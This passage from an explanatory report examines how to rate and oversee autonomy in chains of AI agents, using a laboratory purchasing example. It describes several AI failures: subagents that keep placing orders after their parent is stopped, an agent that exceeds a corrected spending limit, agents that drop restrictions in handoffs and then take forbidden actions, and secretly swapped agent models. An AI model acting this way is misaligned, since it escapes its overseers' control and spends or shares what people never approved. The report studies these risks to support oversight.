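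*OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), another IETF draft, proposes tokens that an agent can narrow and pass on without contacting the authorisation server. This makes handoffs quicker, but the server can no longer refuse them. A rater who finds such tokens should ask how a service would learn that someone had withdrawn permission.

### Subagents that outlive their parent

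Stopping P doesn't necessarily stop N, which can keep running if it is a separate process with its own token. N would then have no caller to receive its questions or report. It would wait indefinitely for an answer about any order over €500, but it could keep placing smaller ones.

The signs that N kept running after P stopped are orders dated after the stop, or a running agent whose caller no longer exists. The simplest test is to stop P halfway through a trial run with a dummy payment service and see whether N places another order.

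A proper stop command has to reach every agent in the tree and also remove their authority, in case one of them doesn't respond. In Ibrahim and Li's graph, removing the manager's delegation to P would also cut off N if N's authority came only through P. Shutting down P's process alone wouldn't cut off N, because the delegation would remain in the graph.

N's permission can also be a lease that ends unless P renews it, say every minute. If P stops, N loses its authority within a minute. An agent that places an order every 20 seconds could still place about three in that time. A shorter lease would allow fewer, but N would then have to pause whenever P was slow to renew it.

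An abrupt stop can leave work half finished, with goods ordered but not paid for. Tripathi and colleagues address a related problem, in which an agent spends its whole budget without producing anything useful. As costs rise, their system restricts the agent to actions that produce something lasting, such as a draft or a checkpoint. N could similarly save a list of its orders and payments after each purchase. This would slow every purchase slightly, but the manager could immediately see which orders still had to be paid for or cancelled.

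The stop command would not reach X or Y, which run on other companies' systems. If N had already sent an order, X could go on filling it, and Y could still book the freight.

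## Rating outside agents and bought services

The manager's organisation can't stop X or Y, read their code, see whether they have started subagents, or find out whether anyone at either company approves what they do. A rater has to work from what those companies disclose, what the contracts require and what N can observe from its end of the link.

How much that comes to depends on the rules that the two organisations share.

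### Three tiers of governance

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, distinguishes three tiers by the minimum governance that two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation deploys and governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations follow common rules, which they agree among themselves or accept from a third party such as a marketplace. In an open environment, there are no rules that everyone must follow, and an agent may not know whom it is dealing with.

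| Tier | What a rater can know | Who can intervene | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | The settings, permissions and records of every agent | The organisation, anywhere in the system | P, the stock counters and N |
| Federated governance | Everything about the organisation's own agents, and whatever the shared rules make others disclose | Each organisation for its own agents; whoever runs the shared platform, for what passes through it | N and X, under a standing supply agreement |
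| Open environment | Everything about the organisation's own agents, and whatever it can verify about the other side | Each organisation for its own agents; nobody for the whole | N and a seller it found on the web |

One chain can include all three tiers. N might buy gloves from a regular supplier and pipette tips from a website it has never used before. A link inside a single company can also be federated, because the Gradient Institute counts a division or a team as an organisation if it governs its own agents.

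N's dealings with X closely match one of the Gradient Institute's examples of federated governance, in which a buyer's agent negotiates with a supplier's agent under a standing agreement. Pactum already runs agents that negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within set limits, but in August 2026 people still represented the suppliers. It is therefore worth asking whether X is an agent or a sales clerk reading N's messages.

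Shared rules can make the other side easier to examine, for example by requiring the buyer and the supplier to test their agents together or to keep signed records that an investigator could later join into one history. A signature shows that the supplier stands by its record, but the record could still be false. Without joint tests, the buyer can test N against a stand-in for X, but the results depend on guesses about how X works.

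Shared rules can also define what words mean. N might mark an order "authorised" because it is within budget, while X takes the word as an instruction to ship the goods today. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests that both agents state the terms of a deal in a fixed format before either commits to it. A person could then compare the two statements, or software could stop the deal if they differ.

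Mistakes are harder to undo across a boundary. In one of the Gradient Institute's examples, a company lets its agent spend $20,000 on server hardware, then corrects the limit to $10,000. The negotiation lasts several days, and the agent checks its authority only at the beginning, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Inside one company, someone could reverse the entry. Here the seller has a deal, and the buyer's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process. A cooling-off period would have given the buyer time to withdraw. For each link that crosses a boundary, a rater should note how long a person has to cancel and what cancelling costs.

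In an open environment, it is safest to assume that another agent may be hostile, however cooperative it seems. An agent can deal honestly for months and then cheat when the stakes are highest. Reputation scores don't solve this, because one agent can register under many identities and have them vouch for one another (a Sybil attack). On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents.

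### Where the five levels run out

On Feng and colleagues' scale, L5 is the closest level for X and Y in relation to the manager, but it doesn't quite fit. At L5, the user can still read the agent's activity logs and stop everything the agent is doing with an emergency off-switch. The manager can do neither with X or Y. N can ask to cancel an order, but that withdraws only one task.

Adding a sixth level would combine two separate facts: how far X acts without consulting anyone, and who can stop it. X might be closely supervised at the supplier, with an employee approving every shipment, even though the manager can't stop it. A rater can record the two facts separately by writing "L5 toward the manager, no off-switch" and adding who does hold the switch, if anyone at the manager's organisation knows.

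The manager has some control over their own side of the link, where someone can stop N from ordering, block payments through Z or turn away a delivery. These steps limit what X can do to the manager's organisation, but they can't retrieve anything N has already handed over. If N sent the supplier a list of staff names and door codes for the delivery driver, the supplier still has that list.

### Four ways to record an unknown party

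Suppose the supplier won't say how X works. The rater still has to write something beside X on the drawing.

| Choice | What the rater writes for X | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the highest level | L5, no off-switch | Needs no cooperation and doesn't overstate human control | Every unknown party gets the same rating |
| Rate only the interface | The level at which X deals with N | N can observe and test it | Leaves out everything behind the interface |
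| Accept a declared level | Whatever the supplier states | Only the supplier knows how X works | The supplier may be wrong, out of date or dishonest |
| Leave it unrated and cap the effects | "Unknown", with limits on money, data and actions | Holds even if the supplier has lied | Some harms are hard to cap |

A default of the highest level is quick to apply and gives suppliers who want a lower rating a reason to disclose more. But it rates a glove supplier with a careful sales team the same as an anonymous website. An organisation that buys from outside agents every day would soon have a list of identical ratings, which wouldn't help it decide which agents to watch.

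An interface rating describes only what N can see. If X sends a quote and waits for N to accept it before doing anything else, X is L4 toward N. A rater can test this by having N place a small order and leave the quote unanswered. This test doesn't cover the rest of the supplier's work, though. X might always wait for N's acceptance and then let Y spend any amount on freight without consulting anyone.

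A declared level can cover what happens behind the interface, and if the supplier puts it in a contract, the buyer has a claim should it prove false. But the declaration describes the agent or service as it was on the day someone wrote it. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, point out that under earlier identity schemes an operator could register an agent properly, build up a good reputation and then secretly replace the agent's model. They propose tying an agent's identity to a fingerprint of its model and comparing its behaviour with that fingerprint while it runs.

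Such a check might detect a switch to a different model, but the autonomy level can change while the model stays the same. If the supplier stopped requiring an employee to approve large shipments, X would go from L4 to L5 toward the supplier's staff, and its model fingerprint would still match.

Capping the effects avoids these problems because it doesn't require knowing anything about X. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, propose giving agents with little established trust a maximum transaction value and mandatory oversight, while letting agents with a strong record work with much less intervention. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a written policy on which outside agents an organisation's agents may deal with, for how much, after what checks, and when they must withdraw.

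For example, suppose N pays in advance and may have at most €1,000 in paid but undelivered orders with any new supplier. N can place two orders of €450 each. A third would bring the total to €1,350, so N has to wait for a delivery. If the supplier is a fraud, the organisation loses €900.

The limit has to cover new suppliers as a group as well as individually. If one fraudster ran ten shops under different names, N could risk up to €1,000 with each of them, or €10,000 in total. The organisation should also be careful about raising the limit after a run of successful orders, because delivering twenty boxes of gloves on time is poor evidence that a supplier will deliver a €5,000 centrifuge on time. Tomašev and colleagues note that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

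Spending caps work less well for harm that isn't financial. They don't prevent the supplier from misusing delivery details or sending latex gloves to an allergic technician. For data, the nearest equivalent to a cap is to send less of it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes agents that work only with placeholders such as "customer ID", while separate software fills in the real values that a particular recipient is allowed to have.

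Leaving X unrated and capping its effects is probably the best default, because the protection doesn't depend on the supplier's honesty. The rater can add an interface rating based on a test and record a declared level as a claim, noting who made it and when. If an organisation's rules require a number for every agent, it makes sense to assume L5.

Bought services need the same treatment if the buyer can't confirm that they follow fixed steps. A limit on the account, for example, would protect the organisation even if the payment company replaced Z with an agent without telling anyone.

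### What the Agent2Agent protocol carries

Several mechanisms could give the rater more information about an outside party or send that party a person's approval. Agent2Agent (A2A), the protocol for work between agents from different companies, is worth considering because X may already use it.

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, explain that an agent on A2A publishes an Agent Card describing its capabilities and how to interact with it. The agent doesn't have to reveal its plans, tools or prompts. This "opaque execution" suits companies that want to trade without exposing how their systems work, but makes it harder to find the cause of a failure or decide who is liable. Xiong and colleagues expect serious use to require fuller records than the protocol guarantees.

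The card is the operator's own description of its agent. How to validate such cards at scale is still an open question, so a card from X is useful evidence of what the supplier claims but weak evidence of anything else.

A2A also supports long tasks, and an agent can update the caller while it works, including to report that the task is blocked. Suppose X reports that delivery will cost €80 more than it quoted and that it needs permission to continue. The message goes to N, the caller, so the pause is a human approval point only if N's software has to forward the question to a person and wait.

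Even then, the manager sees only what X put in its message and N passed on. The manager might learn the price of delivery but not which broker X chose, what Y may do, or whether the booking has already gone through.

Information about Y is even harder to get, because N has no contract with the broker and no connection to the broker's agent. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent monitor the party it calls, sign a report and pass it up the chain. X would report on Y, and N would rely on X's ability to check Y's work. Tomašev and colleagues recommend that an independent body certify X's monitoring, since otherwise N has little reason to trust the report. The supplier might also refuse to report on Y, because it may not want its customers to know which broker it uses.

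Such a report could state that an employee at the broker approved the booking, though that person would never have seen the manager's plan. A2A has no standard place for a chain of signatures either, according to Tomašev and colleagues, and it lets a caller accept a task as complete without checking it further.

### What a payment mandate shows

A signed payment authorisation can give outside parties better evidence of a person's decision than an agent's message can. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates, which are cryptographically signed statements that authorise an agent to spend money for someone. A seller that receives a mandate can check the signature instead of taking N's word that the manager agreed.

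What the signature proves about human approval depends on when the manager signed. The manager might be present and sign after N has put an order together, or might sign in advance and be absent when N buys.

| | Manager present | Manager absent |
|---|---|---|
| When the manager signs | After N has prepared the order | Before N has chosen anything |
| What the manager can have seen | The seller, items, quantities and prices | Their own instruction and its limits |
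| What is still undecided | How the supplier fills and delivers the order | Whatever the instruction leaves open, such as the seller, the items and the number of orders |
| What kind of approval it is | Approval of a single action | A standing rule |

If the manager had signed each order in the purchasing run, there would be 38 mandates, each tied to particular goods. But one mandate signed in advance for up to €20,000 could cover all 38 orders. Every payment would then have valid proof of authorisation, yet each would still trace back to one early decision by someone who hadn't seen a shopping list. The signature would make that decision easier to prove, but it wouldn't show that anyone had approved the particular goods.

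A rater should look at an actual mandate and the screen on which the person signed it. If the screen showed "Approve laboratory supplies, €450" and the items were behind a link, the manager may have approved little more than the amount. Who controls the signing key also matters. Tomašev and colleagues say AP2 lets agents generate, sign and settle transactions autonomously. If P can sign with a key that the manager set up months ago, a valid signature shows only that P agreed.

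Mandates also limit how much money an agent can lose. But Tomašev and colleagues find that AP2 doesn't check whether the seller did the work properly, hold money back until the goods arrive, or provide a way to reclaim a payment. The manager's signature could take the money as far as X, and the organisation would have to settle any complaint about the gloves separately. The mandate also covers only spending, so it wouldn't show that the manager had agreed to let the supplier share the laboratory's address with a freight broker.

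Card companies have started to handle payments by agents too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* reports that Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026 for some customers of two banks, and that it lets the merchant and the banks involved recognise that an agent made the purchase. This prevents N's purchase from passing as the cardholder's own, but it doesn't establish what the cardholder had seen before N bought anything.

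### Autonomy certificates

A rater mainly needs reliable evidence of X's autonomy level, beyond a card that describes the agent and a mandate that authorises a payment. Feng and colleagues propose certificates of maximum autonomy to provide this evidence. Other developers and their agents could look up a certificate using the certified agent's identifier.

The supplier would get one for X as follows:

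1. It gives an independent body a working copy of X and an autonomy case, which is a set of arguments and evidence that X behaves at a certain level and no higher.
2. The body runs its own private tests to see whether X behaves as the case claims.
3. If it does, the body issues a certificate for that level. If not, the supplier has to revise X or the case and submit it again.

The autonomy case is modelled on the safety case, in which a developer argues from evidence that a system is safe in a particular setting. An autonomy case would let a supplier prove something about its system's autonomy without showing its code to every customer.

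The certificate would apply only to the version and setting that the body tested. A supplier that gave X a new tool or moved it to a different environment would have to apply for renewal, although the body could speed this up for minor changes. This rule addresses stale declarations, provided the supplier reports its changes or someone else notices them.

A more basic weakness is that the certificate doesn't guarantee human oversight. A "user" can be another agent, so X could earn an L4 certificate by asking a second machine at the supplier for approval. A rater would need the certificate to specify whether the approver is a person. It would also need to list which calls to other agents the tests covered, because the manager couldn't learn anything about Y from a certificate for X.

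Feng and colleagues proposed the certificates in 2025, but they don't name a body that issues them or an agent that holds one. If a supplier offers a certificate today, the rater should find out who issued it, which version of the agent the issuer tested and what the issuer would do if the supplier changed the agent.

### Who answers for a delegate's delegate

Suppose N orders chemicals that have to stay cold. X passes the job to Y, Y books an ordinary van, and the chemicals, worth €2,700, spoil. Neither the manager nor N chose the van, and neither has any agreement with the broker.

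Tomašev and colleagues would pass liability up the chain of contracts. The manager's organisation claims from the supplier, and the supplier then claims from the broker. The supplier accepted the whole task, so it can't excuse itself by blaming the broker. This is how people usually deal with subcontractors, and it means the manager doesn't have to investigate companies they have never heard of. But it depends on the contracts. If the supplier's terms exclude damage during delivery, the claim against the supplier may fail.

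Long chains make such gaps more likely, since each handoff adds a contract and moves the work further from the person who asked for it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose liability firebreaks, which are points set by contract where an agent must do one of two things:

- accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain
- stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority

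If X reached a firebreak before calling Y, the supplier could agree to cover any loss Y caused. Otherwise X would have to stop until the manager approved using a broker.

The two options affect the rating differently. If the supplier accepts liability, X is still L5 toward the manager, because the manager's organisation may get its €2,700 back but nobody there had a chance to ask for a refrigerated van. If X has to stop and ask, the firebreak is also a human approval point, and X is L4 toward the manager for that decision. A contract that promises compensation is therefore not evidence of human control.

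Accepting liability also requires someone who can pay. X has no money, so the supplier has to make the promise, and the rater should check which company made it, how much it covers and what exceptions it has. If X stops to ask instead, the manager may know nothing about freight and approve whatever Y suggests. Tomašev and colleagues warn against using people as a "moral crumple zone", putting them in the chain to take the blame when they have no meaningful control. To avoid that, X would have to tell the manager what could go wrong when it asks, for instance that the van has no refrigeration.

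Firebreaks are a proposal, and Tomašev and colleagues report no trial of them. The law already has rules for a similar situation among people. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, an agent who properly appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. If a company hires a buyer and the buyer properly appoints an assistant, the buyer is responsible to the company for the assistant's mistakes.

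The analogy with chains of AI agents is limited because X acts for the supplier and so isn't the manager's subagent, even in a loose sense. The supplier's duties come mainly from its contract of sale with the manager's organisation. The analogy works better if the organisation hires an outside purchasing firm and that firm brings in a second one to do some of the buying.

Even there, the rule would apply to the two firms and not to their software, which can't owe the company a duty or pay damages. An AI agent also has no job to lose, so it lacks one of the usual reasons a human assistant has to be careful. A person who appoints an assistant usually knows it, but a purchasing firm's agent might call another company's agent without anyone at the firm having decided to use that company. It could then be hard to decide whether the firm had authorised the appointment.

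Early cases suggest that courts will look for a company to hold responsible for what software does. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian decision that rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In *Mobley v Workday*, also from 2024, an American court let a claim proceed that a company selling AI tools for screening job applicants had acted as the employer's agent. Neither case involved one company's AI agent calling another's.

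Technical records will help in such disputes but won't settle them. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that current protocols can establish that an agent was technically authorised to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the person who granted the authority was entitled to. For each link that leaves the organisation, the rater should therefore record the legal name of the company responsible for the agent and the contract that makes it responsible. For X, that should be easy to find on the supply agreement, but for Y, the manager may have to ask the supplier.

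## Giving the whole chain a level

Many organisations need one autonomy level for each AI system, but the purchasing chain has seven rated agents. Knowing whether a chain can be more autonomous than its agents helps in choosing how to combine the seven levels into one.

### Does autonomy compound?

Each extra layer of agents makes the whole chain more autonomous in some respects but not in others.

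The authority of any one agent need not grow, because scope narrowing keeps each delegate within its caller's authority however many layers there are.

The number of actions that no person approves usually does grow. Suppose a manager approves a plan, and every agent working on it then takes ten actions without asking anyone. That makes 10 unapproved actions if the root agent works alone, 60 if it starts five subagents, and 310 if each of those starts five more. But a shallow chain can also produce many unapproved actions. N placed 38 orders without starting any subagents, and a single agent left running overnight could place hundreds. A rater who wants to know how much happens after each approval should count actions rather than layers.

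Several agents may also be able to do together what none of them could do alone. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns of groups of agents that acquire collective capabilities nobody approved. For example, S1 can read stock records but can't contact suppliers, while N can contact suppliers but can't read the records. Together, they could tell a supplier which laboratory is about to run out of gloves, and the supplier could raise its price.

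Inside one organisation, scope narrowing limits this combined reach to what P may do, but outside agents can extend it further. X can dispatch goods and Y can book a van, though neither P nor the manager has the authority to do either.

### What five handoffs do to a restriction

The original instruction can also drift as agents pass it along, as in the example where P left "latex-free" out of its message to N. Suppose each handoff keeps a restriction with probability 0.95. The probability that the restriction survives five handoffs is

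0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

Almost a quarter of restrictions would disappear, even though each handoff looks reliable. If a plan had ten restrictions, all ten would reach the last agent only 8% of the time.

This calculation assumes that every handoff is equally reliable and that no agent restores a lost restriction. It also assumes that the handoffs are independent, meaning that what happens at one doesn't affect the chances at the next.

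Losses at different handoffs are doubtfully independent if the same model writes every message. Suppose the model always drops the same 5% of restrictions, perhaps because they look unimportant. Then the other 95% survive all five handoffs. Losses could also make further losses more likely, because each vague message gives the next agent less to work from. If the chance of losing a restriction started at 5% and rose by five percentage points at each handoff, only 44% would survive all five.

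*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to restrictions in handoffs. In one office task, an agent has to send a summary to a vendor before a deadline, but the required security review hasn't happened. A model with the full record first identified the obstacle, a second step produced a handoff, and a separate model call then chose an action without seeing the full policy. In all 1,296 episodes of the main experiment, the first step had identified the obstacle correctly.

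Some handoffs stated the restriction in fixed fields: whether to stop, what was missing, who could supply it and what to do in the meantime. These restrictions all survived, and no forbidden action followed. When the handoff went through several rounds of compression, 97.2% of the restrictions were no longer presented as binding. The text might still mention the missing approval, but only as a formality or a caveat.

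The survival rate therefore ranged from 100% to about 3%, depending on the form of the handoff, which is strong evidence against using one fixed rate for every handoff. The experiment doesn't provide a better rate for the formula, because the compression procedures changed the number of handoffs, the wording and the format all at the same time. The tasks were also artificial, and a model simulated each of the longer sequences in a single response.

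A lost restriction also doesn't always lead to a forbidden action. After several rounds of compression, the last agent chose a forbidden action in 31.9% of episodes. Handoffs that deferred responsibility for the obstacle weakened fewer restrictions (76.7%) but led to nearly twice as many forbidden actions (60.8%). In another test, when Sun and colleagues told the last agent to check for authorisation, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%, although the handoffs were just as damaged.

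Losses also appear to build on one another. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) had language models play 56 small text games with hidden rules. Either a single agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history, or eight agents played one round each and passed on a note of at most 300 characters. All six models learned less in the chain. After eight rounds, the chain did about as well as the single agent had after four.

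Liu then changed what the agents could read. When each new agent received the complete record of earlier rounds, the loss disappeared, so changing agents did no harm in itself. When the agents still passed on 300 characters but wrote each note from the complete record, they recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where it was largest, so most of the loss had come from summarising summaries.

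Liu's agents had to discover the rules for themselves, so these figures may not apply to a restriction that a manager states outright. But the remedy would probably still work. If every agent writes its instructions from the manager's plan instead of its caller's message, a restriction is summarized only once before it reaches any given agent. On the earlier assumption, it would then have a 0.95 chance of surviving at any depth. Two chains with five handoffs each can therefore drift by very different amounts, so a rater can't work out the drift by counting handoffs.

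### Formulas for combining the levels

Depth is a poor guide, so a rater might try to calculate the chain's level from the agents' own levels. The levels toward the caller are 3 for P, 4 for N, and 5 for S1, S2, S3, X and Y.

| Rule | Result | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Take the root agent's level | 3 | Ignores the buying |
| Take the highest level | 5 | Gives the stock counters as much influence as the buyer |
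| Take the lowest level | 3 | Describes the agent with the most supervision |
| Take the mean | 4.57 | Treats ranks as measurements |
| Take the mean without the stock counters | 4.25 | Treats ranks as measurements, after someone has decided which agents to leave out |

The root agent's level is the easiest to find, and it accurately describes the experience of the manager, who edits a plan, has P carry it out, and reads a report. But the chain would still be rated L3 if N lost its €500 limit or started paying strangers.

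Taking the highest level avoids that kind of understatement. But a chain with only P and the stock counters would also be L5, even though it could only read records. An organisation using this rule would put as much effort into supervising a stocktake as into supervising purchases.

The mean is a poor compromise because adding harmless agents can raise it more than removing a safeguard does. If P used ten stock counters instead of three, the seven extra agents would be harmless, but the mean would rise by 0.21. If N's developer removed the €500 rule, which is the chain's only rule for reviewing large orders, and N became L5, the mean would rise by only 0.14.

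Leaving out the counters fixes that example, but averaging the levels is still a problem. The five levels are ranks. The scale doesn't define the distances between them, and nobody has shown that the step from L4 to L5 is the same size as the step from L3 to L4. Suppose one chain has agents at L3 and L5 and another has two agents at L4. If the steps are equal, both chains average 4. If the step to L5 is twice as large as the others, the first chain averages 4.5 and looks more autonomous than the second. If it is half as large, the first chain averages 3.75 and looks less autonomous.

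### The weakest link

Taking the lowest level sounds cautious, because people often judge a chain by its weakest link. Baxi (2026), in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, uses a rule of this kind to decide how much economic power agents should have. Each agent takes three tests: whether it keeps to constraints when instructions are compressed, whether it resists made-up facts, and how it responds to pressure in ethical dilemmas. Its score on each test corresponds to a tier, and a higher tier lets it take riskier actions with larger budgets. Baxi's rule uses a minimum twice:

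tier of an agent = the lowest of its three test tiers

tier of a chain = the lowest tier of any agent in it

Suppose P reaches tier 4 on all three tests, while N reaches tiers 4, 4 and 2. N is a tier 2 agent, so P and N together may do only tier 2 work. This prevents P from passing its permissions to an agent that hasn't qualified for them. Baxi also shows that a group of agents with different weaknesses can't reach a higher tier by passing work among themselves.

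The rule is cautious here because a high tier means that an agent is fit for the job. But people are less involved at a high autonomy level, so the lowest level belongs to the agent they supervise most closely. In the purchasing chain, taking the lowest level gives L3, which is P's level and the same reassuring result as under the root rule.

To apply the weakest-link idea properly, a rater would have to reverse the scale and measure human involvement as 6 minus the level. The seven values would be 3, 1, 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1. The lowest, and so the weakest link, is 1, which corresponds to L5. The cautious rule is therefore to give the chain its highest autonomy level, even though a harmless stock counter can then set the level for the whole chain.

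Even for fitness, the minimum can be too high. If five agents each do their part correctly 95% of the time and their errors are independent, the minimum is 95%, but all five succeed only 77% of the time. Agents that pass every test separately can also fail together, for instance if N and X use the word "authorised" differently. Baxi's proof that the tiers can't be combined to gain permissions doesn't show that a chain is as reliable as its weakest agent.

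One part of Baxi's method is also useful for autonomy. The chain in the formula includes only the path from the first agent to the one that finally acts. S1 isn't on the path from the manager to a payment, so its level doesn't affect the result for payments.

### Rating the whole system at ExxonMobil

A rater can assess the whole chain as one system instead of combining the agents' levels. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) do this in *Separating Capability from Permission* for two systems at ExxonMobil, where they work. They use one scale for what a system can do and another for what the company lets it do.

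| | Capability level: what the system can do | Allowed autonomy level: what people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give a result when someone calls it | Carry out the task and call the agent for parts of it |
| 2 | Help people make decisions | Give instructions, then decide and act on the agent's advice |
| 3 | Complete tasks that people define | Supervise; actions need approval, must be reversible or must have safeguards |
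| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | Set goals and limits, but don't approve individual actions |
| 5 | Run a whole operation | Set policies |

The capability level (C1 to C5) sets the maximum allowed level (A1 to A5). Reviewers then judge whether the risk at a given allowed level is acceptable, and choose a lower level if it isn't. If the risk is too high even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system.

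The first system finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. A supervising agent passes requests to specialised subagents, each rated C3. When asked to "find and fix data gaps", the supervisor has one subagent find the gaps, a second diagnose the cause and a third start a repair job. Zheng and colleagues rate the whole system C4 because it breaks a goal into steps and coordinates several agents to reach it. ExxonMobil deployed it at A3, so a person monitors the results and approves consequential actions. An unchecked repair could corrupt data used elsewhere.

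The subagents are all at level 3, so taking the mean, highest or lowest of their levels could not have produced that C4. Yet a supervisor with several subagents doesn't always add a level. The second system, which answers engineers' questions about oil and gas wells, also has a supervisor and specialised subagents, but the supervisor normally sends each question to a single specialist. Zheng and colleagues rate the whole system C3, with some signs of C4. ExxonMobil deployed it at A2, where it only gives advice, because a wrong choice of equipment is hard to undo once the equipment is down a well.

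These cases are good evidence that capability can depend on how agents work together, but weaker evidence about autonomy. Agents can gain a new ability by cooperating, but the number of agents that helped prepare the repair job doesn't affect whether it has to wait for a person's approval.

Zheng and colleagues also designed the scales and assessed their own company's systems. They plan to study how judgements vary between applications, but these two cases can't show whether an independent rater would choose the same levels.

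Rated as one system, the purchasing chain would probably be A4, because the manager sets a goal and a budget and N then places orders without approval for each one. This rating is more sensible than any the formulas gave, and adding stock counters wouldn't change it. But it doesn't show that the manager may be able to stop a €5,000 order but not a €450 one. A3 has a similar problem, since one A3 system might ask a person before every action while another acts first and relies on being able to undo the action.

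### What military robotics tried

The problem of giving one level to a system with many parts is older than language-model agents. In the 2000s NIST, the US standards institute, led a working group on autonomy levels for unmanned vehicles and other robots. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang and Messina, 2007) sets out the group's method, which scores a system on the complexity of its mission, the difficulty of its environment and its independence from people.

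Evaluators divide a mission into subtasks, and divide those again until the pieces are small enough to score. They then average the scores upward until the whole mission has one. In an example about military reconnaissance, a subtask scores 6 on one measure and 8 on another, and the second measure has a weight of 1.2. The calculation is

(6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8

A true weighted average would divide by the sum of the weights, 2.2, and give 7.1. The working group had no guidelines yet for choosing weights. Until it did, evaluators were to give each measure a weight of zero or one and every task a weight of one.

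A weighted average with equal weights has the same problem as the mean. If counting in each of the three laboratories scores 5 and buying scores 4, the purchasing mission scores 4.75 with equal weights, but 4 if the rater gives counting a weight of zero. The score depends on the choice of weights, and a rater who already knows that only the buying matters has little reason to calculate an average.

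NIST's working group generally agreed that a single number for all three aspects was "over simplified", and noted that the gaps between levels might not be constant. It also asked whether a total would be useful, since a system scoring 5, 5 and 5 has the same total as one scoring 2, 5 and 8. The group illustrated why independence needs context with a washing machine, which needs no help during a cycle but isn't highly autonomous in any interesting sense. Much the same is true of the stock counters, which are L5 without being highly autonomous in that sense.

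The US Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) went further and recommended replacing levels of autonomy. The Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, had reviewed many studies of levels and concluded that they didn't help people design systems. A commentary in War on the Rocks, a national security website, attributes this to how rarely published levels agree. The Board complained about competing definitions, but it also had a more basic objection.

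A mission has many functions, some running at the same time. People and computers can divide the work differently for each function, and the division can change from one phase to the next. For example, a drone might take off and land by itself but have a person choose what it photographs. Giving the drone a single level wrongly suggests that it operates in one way for the whole mission. According to the Defense Science Board, designers had misunderstood Sheridan's levels, which described how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment.

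The Board was advising people who design and buy military vehicles, and it worried that levels drew attention to the computer and away from how people and computers work together. A rough ranking may be good enough for someone deciding how closely to supervise an existing chain, but the objection about functions still applies. During one task, the purchasing chain counts stock, places orders and arranges freight, with different human involvement in each. The Board recommended that designers decide explicitly which functions belong to people and which to computers, in each phase and at each level of command, and a rater can do something similar with effects.

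### One level for each kind of effect

A per-effect profile lists the kinds of effect a chain can have and gives each one a level. The level depends on the human approvals that cover the effect. An approval covers an effect if the work must wait for it, the person can see the details that matter, and no agent can change those details afterwards without asking again. The rule is:

level of an effect = the lowest level of any human approval that covers it, or L5 if there is none

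The level of an approval comes from Feng and colleagues' scale, so a yes-or-no approval counts as L4.

The profile for the purchasing chain looks like this, assuming that P must forward N's requests about large orders to the manager.

| Kind of effect | Path from the manager | Human approval that covers it | Level toward the manager | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders up to €500 | P, N | None | L5 | €500 each; no limit on the number |
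| Orders over €500 | P, N | The manager approves each one | L4 | The €20,000 budget, if software enforces it |
| Payments | P, N, Z | None | L5 | None, unless Z or the account has one |
| Messages to suppliers | P, N | None | L5 | None |
| Shipments | P, N, X | None at the manager's organisation | L5, no off-switch | What N orders, if the supplier keeps to it |
| Freight bookings | P, N, X, Y | None at the manager's organisation | L5, no off-switch | Unknown |

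The stock counters have no row because they only read records. The manager's early review of the plan was too general to cover any of the effects, but the rater should still mention it beside the profile.

Payments are L5 even for large orders. If the manager approves a €5,000 centrifuge, N could still tell Z to pay €6,000. Payments for approved orders would become L4 only if software compared each payment with the order the manager had approved.

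If we change the chain so that P may answer N's requests itself, all the formulas give the same results as before, but orders over €500 move from L4 to L5 in the profile.

Now suppose the manager approves a complete shopping list before N starts, and the ordering software blocks anything that isn't on it. P is still L3 and N is still L4 toward P, so the formulas don't change. But the manager has seen every item, quantity and price, so orders up to €500 move from L5 to L4. If N instead had to stop at every €2,000 of spending, eight of the 38 orders would be L4 and the other 30 would stay at L5.

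The profile uses the lowest level along a path because one genuine approval is enough to involve a person, even if every other agent on the path acts without asking. Taking the lowest level doesn't work across different effects, because the manager's approval of a centrifuge doesn't cover what N writes to a supplier. If a rater has to reduce the profile to one number, the cautious choice is the highest level among the effects that matter.

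The profile has its own weaknesses. The rater may overlook an effect, which then gets no row and no level. The path also shows only who delegated to whom, so it can leave out an agent that supplied bad information. If S1 overlooks a full cupboard, N will order supplies that nobody needs, although S1 isn't on the path to the order. The rater can deal with this by noting beside each effect what information it relies on and whether a person checks it.

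Effects that require more than one agent need rows too. S1 and N can reveal a shortage to a supplier only by working together, so a rater who listed only what each agent can do alone would miss that effect. The number of rows is partly a matter of judgement. It makes sense to split a kind of effect into several rows only where the human approval or the limit differs, as it does at €500. Otherwise a developer could hide one worrying row among dozens of harmless ones.

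### The case for a single number

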